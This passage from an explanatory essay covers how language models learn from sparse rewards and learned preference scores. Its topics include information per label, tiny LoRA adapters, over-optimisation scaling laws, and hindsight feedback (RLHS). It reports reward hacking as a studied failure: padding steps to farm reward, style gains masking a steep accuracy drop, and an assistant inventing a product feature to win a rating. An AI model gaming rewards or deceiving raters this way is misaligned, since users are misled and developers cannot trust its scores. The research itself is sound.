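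Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips from a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. They also proved that unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward function with the right optimal behaviour if the comparisons are based on regret, but not, in some tasks, if they are based on total reward.

The two models agree when a labeller compares single answers to the same prompt. The best available answer is the same for both, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The distinction matters again when a labeller judges one turn of a conversation or a few steps of an agent's work. A clarifying question, for example, may be worth little in itself but make a much better answer possible later. A labeller who thinks in terms of regret credits the question for making that answer possible, so the fitted score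 includes a guess about turns that nobody has seen.

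## How much a model can learn from one reward

A reward can be sparse in three ways: human labels may be scarce, a whole answer may get only one score, and that score may carry little information. RLVR avoids the shortage of labels because a program can check every attempt. In both RLHF and RLVR, the more predictable a score is, the less information it carries.

### Bits in a label and in a test result

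One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. An event with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits when it happens, so a yes-or-no result conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When comparing pairs of answers, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If one answer in each pair really is better, and each contractor independently picks it with probability q, two contractors agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is about 84%. Before the label arrives, the two answers are equally likely to be better, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards H(0.84) ≈ 0.64 bit remains, where H is the binary entropy, so the label conveys about 0.36 bit. This calculation doesn't apply if the contractors disagree because their tastes differ, since there is then no shared right answer.

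The pairs from one ranking overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons. Nine answers make 36 pairs but have only 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits. A ranking of four answers carries at most 4.6 bits. InstructGPT's 33,207 training rankings therefore held at most about 150,000 bits if each covered four answers, or 610,000 if each covered nine. That is 19 to 77 kilobytes, even if the contractors made no mistakes. The reward model could then score millions of answers, but those scores added no information about the contractors' preferences.

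For a pass/fail reward, the information depends on how often the policy passes.

| Pass rate | Average bits per attempt | Chance that eight attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

When a policy passes a task 1% of the time, each success provides 6.6 bits of information but each failure provides only 0.014 bits, so the average attempt provides little. The average is the same for a task the policy passes 99% of the time.

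Pretraining gives a model far more information per token than reinforcement learning does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of text provides at most 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Once the model can predict text fairly well, this falls to about 3 bits and stays there for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard reasoning problem can run to more than 10,000 tokens and return at most 1 bit. For agents working on long software tasks, the essay's guess is a million tokens per attempt. Across these two cases, pretraining would provide 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token.

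This gap comes partly from length and partly from checking guesses instead of revealing answers. If a model gives the right one-token answer to a question 1% of the time, showing it that answer conveys 6.6 bits, while telling it whether its own guess was right conveys 0.08 bits on average. At a 50% pass rate, both convey 1 bit. Reinforcement learning therefore compares worst with showing the right answer when the model is weak, which is a good reason to pretrain first.

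### Training thirteen parameters

If a reward carries so little information, a few trainable parameters should be able to hold everything the model learns from it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Only A and B change in training, and γ is constant. The rank is the number of columns in B, so a rank-1 adapter is the smallest possible.

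Policy-gradient methods such as PPO compute each update by multiplying a direction by an advantage. The direction makes the sampled answer more likely, and it depends only on the answer and the current policy. The advantage measures how much better than expected the answer scored, so it is the only part that depends on what the task rewards. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, an attempt conveys at most log₂ B bits about the task, or 1 bit if the reward is pass or fail.

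In the lab's experiment on MATH, the policy made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it could receive at most about 320,000 bits from the rewards. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, or about 6 million bits in this adapter. As predicted, rank-1 adapters did as well as training the whole network, both on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Adapters of different sizes also followed nearly the same learning curve as full training on DeepMath, a larger and harder collection. When the lab trained on written examples instead, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

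*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that fixes a set of random directions in which the weights can move and trains only how far they move along each. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

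They then trained the model on harder problems, with these results:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 196 parameters gave 87% of the average gain from training all of them. But the untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K in one experiment and 88.2% in the other. Differences in how researchers prompt and grade a model can evidently change its score by 12 points, and some of the first experiment's 15-point gain may have come from learning the expected format. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many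 trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. Thinking Machines Lab had chosen Llama for MATH and GSM8K to avoid that difficulty.

These results fit the bit count but don't prove that it explains them. If it does, a reward with more bits should need a larger adapter. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project, by training Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with one reward per answer, per step or per token. Rank-1 adapters matched full training in all three cases. With one reward per answer, they reached 55.0%, compared with 55.3% for full training. But each run had only 1,600 attempts, so even the per-token reward may not have filled the smallest adapter. Adapter size also affects more than capacity. *Structure Over Scale*, a 2026 conference paper, reports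 that raising the rank past a threshold can make training on pass/fail rewards collapse.

### Why a few bits can be enough

If pretraining has already given a model a million ways to approach a problem, 20 bits of information from rewards are enough to pick out a good one. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, enough to specify one of 2²⁰⁸ different updates. The same reasoning predicts that rewards will be hopeless for teaching a language from scratch, because nearly every attempt would fail and the model would need to learn far more than a few hundred bits.

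The content of the bits also matters. Most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any given task, such as the exact wording of somebody's hasty online comment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives this example and concedes that the comparison may matter much less than it first appears to. A reward indicates only whether the attempt succeeded, which is what the developer wants to improve. Receiving a million times fewer bits therefore doesn't mean that a model makes a million times less progress on the task. The essay still raises the concern that a model may become excellent at the tasks it trains on while gaining little elsewhere.

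Morris and colleagues apply the same idea to written solutions. A solution doesn't indicate which tokens made it correct, so supervised training has to fit the author's phrasing along with the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to success correlate with high rewards across many attempts, while the effects of other features cancel out.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, compared how much adapters memorise under supervised training and reinforcement learning. They trained the same kind of adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised training on the written answers or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. To estimate memorisation, they measured how much better each adapter predicted its own training answers than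 comparable unseen ones, and subtracted the gap for adapters trained on other additions. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and GRPO about 57.

In a second task, they hid random codes among ordinary questions about personnel records. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training set, the policy guessed it in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts, so it almost never received a reward for it. It never guessed any of the eight-digit codes.

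A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure provides at most one bit of information about the task, but when a policy already produces an answer often, rewarding that answer reinforces every token in it. With this reward, the simplest policy-gradient update is the same as supervised training on the policy's own successful answers, so the policy can't learn an answer from the reward if it never writes that answer.

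### From one score to hundreds of tokens

The advantage belongs to the whole answer, and training has to turn it into changes for individual tokens. The basic method gives every token the same advantage:

update = A · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where A is the answer's advantage, y_t its t-th token, y_<t the text before that token, and ∇ log π the direction in which the parameters must move to make the token more likely.

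Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a word problem and four are correct. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 gives each correct solution an advantage of +0.5 and each incorrect one −0.5. All eight begin with "Let's solve this", so the four pushes up and four pushes down on that opening cancel. Five solutions convert minutes to hours, and four of those are correct, so that step gets a net push of 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5. Three solutions happen to contain the word "clearly", and two of those are correct, so "clearly" gets a net push of 0.5 even though it didn't help solve the problem. Over many problems, these coincidences average out while the useful step keeps gaining. Longer answers contain more coincidences, so it takes more attempts to separate them from the steps that mattered.

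PPO usually adds a value network, which estimates the final score from an unfinished answer. If the estimate drops sharply after a step, the tokens in that step get a lower advantage than the ones before it. This helps only to the extent that the network's estimates are accurate.

A reward model's score and a test result both go through this procedure, so credit assignment is equally hard in RLHF and RLVR for answers of the same length.

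### Grading every step or every token

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of waiting for the end. Gernitis used one called Math-Shepherd, which estimates whether a step is on a path to a correct answer. The policy's accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 48%, then collapsed to zero. The training code credited each token with the sum of the scores for all later steps, so the policy could collect more reward by writing more steps. Eventually it wrote until it reached the length limit and stopped giving answers. The collapse probably started with the updates, which had become about nine times larger than normal before the solutions grew long.

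This failure came from adding up the scores. Developers can avoid it by crediting each step with the change in the estimated chance of success. If the process reward model puts that chance at 60% before a step and 20% after it, the step gets −0.4. The credits for a whole solution then add up to the final estimate minus the first one, however many steps there are. Padding by itself therefore doesn't raise the total, though a policy could still gain reward from steps that the reward model overrates.

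Token-level distillation grades every token, using a stronger model as the teacher. In the on-policy version, which Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the student writes an answer and each token earns

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is −2.3 in natural logarithms. If the teacher would have given it 60%, the reward is +0.18. The lab's example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher's largest penalties went to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong answer at the end got no penalty, because the teacher would also have predicted it after that reasoning.

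The extra detail can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the Qwen3 developers showing that reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation brought the same model to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as increasingly common in training reasoning models and agents.

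But distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability, which usually came from some earlier reward. It also rewards the model for matching the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. In Gernitis's experiment, training by distillation ended at 43% and training with a reward for correct answers ended at 52%, although distillation gave a score for every token. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend using sparse rewards on models that can explore and find better behaviour, then using token-level teaching to pass that behaviour on to other models.

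Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, followed that recipe with Qwen3.5-4B, training a teacher with RLVR and distilling it into a student with a TinyLoRA adapter. On mathematics, the student earned about 10% more reward during training than a TinyLoRA model trained directly with RLVR. A dense signal therefore works well in a tiny adapter when it is applied to the model's own text. This qualifies the earlier explanation, since supervised training with few parameters seems to do badly because the model has to imitate somebody else's text, not because of the number of bits.

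Small updates have another benefit, which was the reason for the experiment: they make it possible to prove that a model will do well on new problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems from the same source is no lower than accuracy on the training problems minus

(1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the update, m the number of training problems and n the number of attempts at each. With 456,285 mathematics problems, 64 attempts and δ = 0.05, an update of 5,000 bits costs about 7 percentage points. An update of 5 million bits costs more than 200, which makes the guarantee worthless. After compressing their adapters further, Zhu and colleagues could guarantee accuracies above the untrained model's in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guarantee says nothing about problems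 of a different kind.

### When feedback at the end is enough

The theory of reinforcement learning gives two answers to how much a learner loses when it sees only the total reward. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the loss can be modest. For episodes of H steps, the number of attempts needed to get within ε of the best policy grows as

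C · H³ / ε²

which is only about H times as many as comparable methods need when they see a reward at every step. C is the coverability of the problem. It is small when one fixed collection of situations and actions represents what any policy under consideration would encounter. Language has so many possible continuations that C could be enormous, unless training considers only policies close to the pretrained model.

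The same paper also constructs two-step problems where the reward depends on d features. The number of attempts needed grows as d² with a reward at each step, but exponentially in d with only the total. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a similar result for learning from recorded attempts. If an attempt counts only when every step succeeds, the number of recordings needed can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps.

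A combination lock with 20 on-off switches has 1,048,576 possible settings. If the lock signals only when every switch is right, opening it could take that many tries, but if it clicks for each correct switch, 20 tries are enough. Pretraining helps by making the right combination more likely. A policy that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes about 12% of its attempts, which is plenty to learn from, while one that gets each step right 50% of the time completes about one in a million.

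Chen and colleagues prove that learning from preferences between pairs of attempts takes as many attempts as learning from each attempt's total reward, up to logarithmic factors and a constant, even though they describe preferences as weaker feedback. The constant depends on how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. The recorded-data paper also finds that its main guarantee for outcome labels holds for preferences, up to constants.

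These theorems support RLHF less than they might seem to. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true total reward, so they don't cover a labeller who has to guess whether a plan will work. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also collects new comparisons as the policy changes, and fits the reward function and the policy's expected returns together. They show that fitting a reward model first and then using it to explore can fail completely in the worst case, because the learner gets stuck where its attempts reveal nothing useful. Standard RLHF also fits the reward model first, though it starts from a pretrained policy and a broad set of labelled answers.

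### Which reward is sparser

Outcome rewards are often sparser than RLHF rewards. Suppose a policy solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 64 attempts, there is a 94% chance that all of them fail. They then all get the same score, so if the baseline is the average score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. A reward model would give the 64 failures different scores, so training could begin at once. This could help if solutions that nearly worked score higher, but not if the higher scores go to wrong solutions that read well.

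Developers can make outcome rewards more informative by giving credit for each test passed or by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. If the policy solves a problem half the time, a reliable check gives one bit of information about whether an attempt is correct. A human comparison gives about 0.36 bits about which of two answers is better, though both may be wrong.

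## What happens when a model is optimised against a learned preference score

A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, most of them written by the starting policy or similar models. If the longer answers in that set were usually better, the reward model may reward length, even in answers far longer than any that people judged. This does little harm while the policy's answers resemble those that people compared. But training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, including ones that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation begins when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to predict falls.

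An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers. The starting policy gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 if the answer has a confident tone, which only the third one has. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks reliable on 98% of what the policy writes, but it puts the worst answer first. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these results:

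| KL penalty β | Share of the third answer | Average reward-model score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With the stronger penalty, the model shifts mostly from the second answer to the first, and quality improves. The third answer becomes dominant when the penalty is weaker.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

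Tracking this in real RLHF would take a huge number of human labels, because people would have to judge answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

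They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, without any training. Best-of-n has a known distance from the starting policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and scores shifted so that the starting policy gets 0, these curves fitted the results:

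best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients that differ for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The first curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which gives d = α/(2β) and a gold score of α²/(4β). The score returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

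Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or KL = 6.25.

| Answers sampled | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In best-of-n sampling, 10 samples achieve 72% of the possible gain, and 60,000 samples do slightly worse than 100 samples. The gain would fall back to zero at about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

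Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size. A larger policy gained less from training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

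Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike the training data, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, answers that score 2 points above average have true scores that average 1 point above. True quality then rises half as fast as the proxy's score but never falls.

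The gold model is itself a reward model and can make mistakes. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy chose "A sponge", the correct answer, when picking from 10 answers, and a tornado when picking from 100. When picking from 30,000, it chose a pothole, described as "a structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored this above the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data, but not the gold model's own mistakes.

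### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

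σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL the policy may use, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data support a KL of about log 6,001 ≈ 8.7. A larger KL adds nothing to the bound and risks over-optimisation. To double the gain, the logarithm would have to quadruple, which means going from 6,000 relevant answers to about 10¹⁵.

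Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the data are stronger evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. As in 2022, no people took part. The researchers also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

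The rise and fall also appears when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. But not every imperfect reward produces this curve. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm. Other kinds of error can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

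### Length, tone and other shortcuts

Length, formatting and a confident tone are easy to detect and often accompany good answers, so a reward model can predict many human choices from them. Length accounted for part of the gain in the early summarisation experiments, and Gao and colleagues mention policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly.

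*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured several such features in a model trained to answer legal questions. After training on an imperfect reward, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A score for how confident and lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so a reader who judged by style would have thought the model had improved. But accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and only 4 changed the other way. This is an extreme case, because the reward had almost no correlation with accuracy during training. The change in style may not have caused the errors.

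Developers can try to remove a known bias from a reward model. One method for length bias trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and uses only the second to train the policy. This requires knowing the bias in advance, and some questions do need a long answer. If labellers prefer answers that flatter them, a reward model that predicts this preference is accurate, and the problem is in the labels.

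### Limits of the KL penalty

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did. At any given KL, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but the same gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², and a policy behaves like the starting model except that it gives an answer with such an error a fraction 1/t of the time. Errors larger than t average 2t, so the policy's average reward rises by about 2 points. This requires a KL of 0.14 for t = 10 but only 0.006 for t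 = 1,000, because the policy then changes its behaviour in just one answer in a thousand. If t is large enough, a policy of this kind can gain any amount of reward for almost no penalty, while its answers are no better than before.

If the chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t) instead, the same policy gains only about 1 point. Its KL is 0.67 for t = 10 and 0.99 for t = 1,000, so a larger t does not bring the KL close to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

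In tests of two open reward models, the scores looked light-tailed. If 1% of a policy's outputs used the highest-reward token sequence found by a search, the policy would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely with such reward models, and capping the reward rules it out. But the independence condition usually fails in practice, since a reward model that scores longer answers higher makes its largest errors on padded answers, and this is enough to cause ordinary over-optimisation.

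A small KL also doesn't guarantee that the model has changed little. Between steps 15 and 45 of training in *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL reached only 0.007. Training software often logs KL per token. If this figure is per token, the KL for a whole answer would be much larger.

### More robust reward models and fresh comparisons

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and combining their scores, for example by taking the lowest. If one model overrates an unusual answer by accident, another probably won't. Combining scores doesn't correct errors that all the models share. If they all learned to favour long answers from the same labels, even the lowest score for a padded answer will be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do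 not eliminate reward hacking".

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use an information bottleneck to train a reward model that compresses each answer into an internal summary. Training favours summaries that predict human choices and penalises any other information they keep about the answer. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model had summaries far from those of the starting policy's answers. Developers can therefore penalise outlying summaries during training, or stop when too many appear. Miao and colleagues argue that this leaves the policy freer than a KL penalty, which restricts every token, including harmless changes of wording. But the bottleneck removes only information that doesn't help predict the labels, so if labellers tend to choose longer answers, training encourages the reward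 model to keep information about length.

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the answers that the policy gives now, and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and start with a fresh reward model, the total is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the extra rounds add βd log k. At the peak of the single-round curve the score is βd, so four rounds covering the same distance would raise it by a factor of 1 + log 4 ≈ 2.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation did shrink from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for improvement.

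Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why fresh comparisons are more informative than old ones. If the starting policy gives excellent answers once in a thousand attempts, a fixed dataset of its answers rarely compares two excellent ones. After one update, excellent answers might make up a tenth of the total, so the next batch provides much more information about which is best. In a simplified model of DPO, Kim and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to get within an error ε grows as log(1/ε) with fresh batches, provided each batch is large enough, and as 1/ε² with a fixed dataset in the worst case. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 doubles the first number and multiplies the second by 100. But fresh batches require labellers to keep working throughout training. Developers often use a language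 model instead, and the policy can then over-optimise against that model's preferences.

### Why fit a reward model at all

DPO trains directly on the comparisons. Fitting a reward model to them first adds no information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

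In practice, the two-stage approach did better than ordinary DPO at training models to summarise Reddit posts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares the two using the same preference data, starting model and loss function. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. GPT-4o then compared each version's summaries with human-written ones. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 49.7% for ordinary DPO, 52.2% after a second pass through the data, and 56.1% for the two-stage version. Running the second stage on top of ordinary DPO gave 59.3%, without any new human labels.

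Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging is often simpler than generating. In a maze, a judge only has to check whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. A reward model can therefore learn a good rule for judging from a dataset too small to teach the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then finds behaviour that satisfies the rule, which takes computation but no further labels.

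They found some support for this in the reward models. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote the summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best one about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. The evidence for other explanations was weaker. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely helped, which would be surprising if the benefit came simply from more training examples.

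The explanation also predicts that the advantage disappears when generating is as easy as judging. For two-word summaries, the second stage raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Another test scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A judge would have to know the reference, and a policy that knew it could copy it. The second stage did not improve the score, which was 0.354 before and 0.352 after. The tests used small models and one kind of task, but either could easily have contradicted the explanation.

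Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that either two-stage training or DPO can have the advantage. With unlimited data, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour. DPO does at least as well if the policy can represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can't represent the true reward. With limited data, two-stage training has an advantage when only a few features matter. In a case that Shi and colleagues construct, the true reward depends on k of d features. After n comparisons, the error is at least of order d/n for DPO, but about (k log d)/n for a reward model designed to look for a few features. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, DPO's error is about a hundred times larger, ignoring constants.

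DPO doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality in such methods also declines at high KL, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. The policy still learns from a limited set of comparisons which features go with winning answers, and it can overuse those features.

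## Judging an answer before its consequences are known

Over-optimisation happens because a reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly. Even a perfect reward model would reproduce the mistakes people make when they read an answer. A labeller who compares two pieces of advice has to guess, mostly from the advice itself, how each would turn out if somebody followed it. Advice can therefore score well because it is good or because it makes the labeller expect a good result, and training reinforces it either way. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton call this kind of reward "prejudgement".

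Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing for the only set left in the shop doesn't give the resolution. Three in ten such sets have 8K. Buying the set is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, so a purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while buying nothing is worth 0. If an AI assistant admits that the listing doesn't give the resolution, the shopper leaves. If it says that the set has 8K, the shopper is 95% sure of this, expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and buys. The shopper will prefer the made-up answer when rating the conversation on the spot, but will usually prefer the honest one when rating it after switching on the television.

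### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the two quantities behind these ratings. In simplified notation,

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and s is the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K. U(s, z) is the total value the user can expect from acting on z when the world is in state s, with later rewards discounted. b(s | z) is the user's beliefs about the world, and P(s) is a separate world model's estimate. The conversation influences the user's action in both the foresight and hindsight values. In the foresight value, it also influences the beliefs used to judge that action. After the assistant's false claim about the television, the foresight value is 0.9 and the hindsight value is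 −0.4.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) collects feedback after the evaluator has seen a simulated result of the user's decision. A language model acts as the world model and produces the simulation. Its prompt can leave out the conversation, so that nothing the assistant writes can change the simulated facts. An inaccurate world model still skews training somewhat. If it wrongly assumed that most cheap televisions have 8K, training would favour recommending them, but a more persuasive sales pitch for the same television would not increase the reward.

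Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a limited amount of hindsight can miss. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and later rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, the difference in value between two courses of events is off by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF. It falls to 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. The bound covers only what the evaluator has not yet seen, and it assumes they correctly judge what has already happened.

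### Shopping, restaurants and courses

To test the method, the researchers built three tasks in which an assistant helps a user choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. In each conversation, the user has three options and one absolute requirement. The assistant sees a table with the price and eight features of every option, with some entries marked as unspecified, and the user has to ask for this information. Llama 3.1 70B played the user, the world model and the evaluator, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The assistants were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

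The researchers could calculate the true utility of each decision. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that lacks the required feature scores −1. If the chosen option has the feature, its score is the price of the cheapest such option divided by its own price. In one test, two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

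The table gives the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

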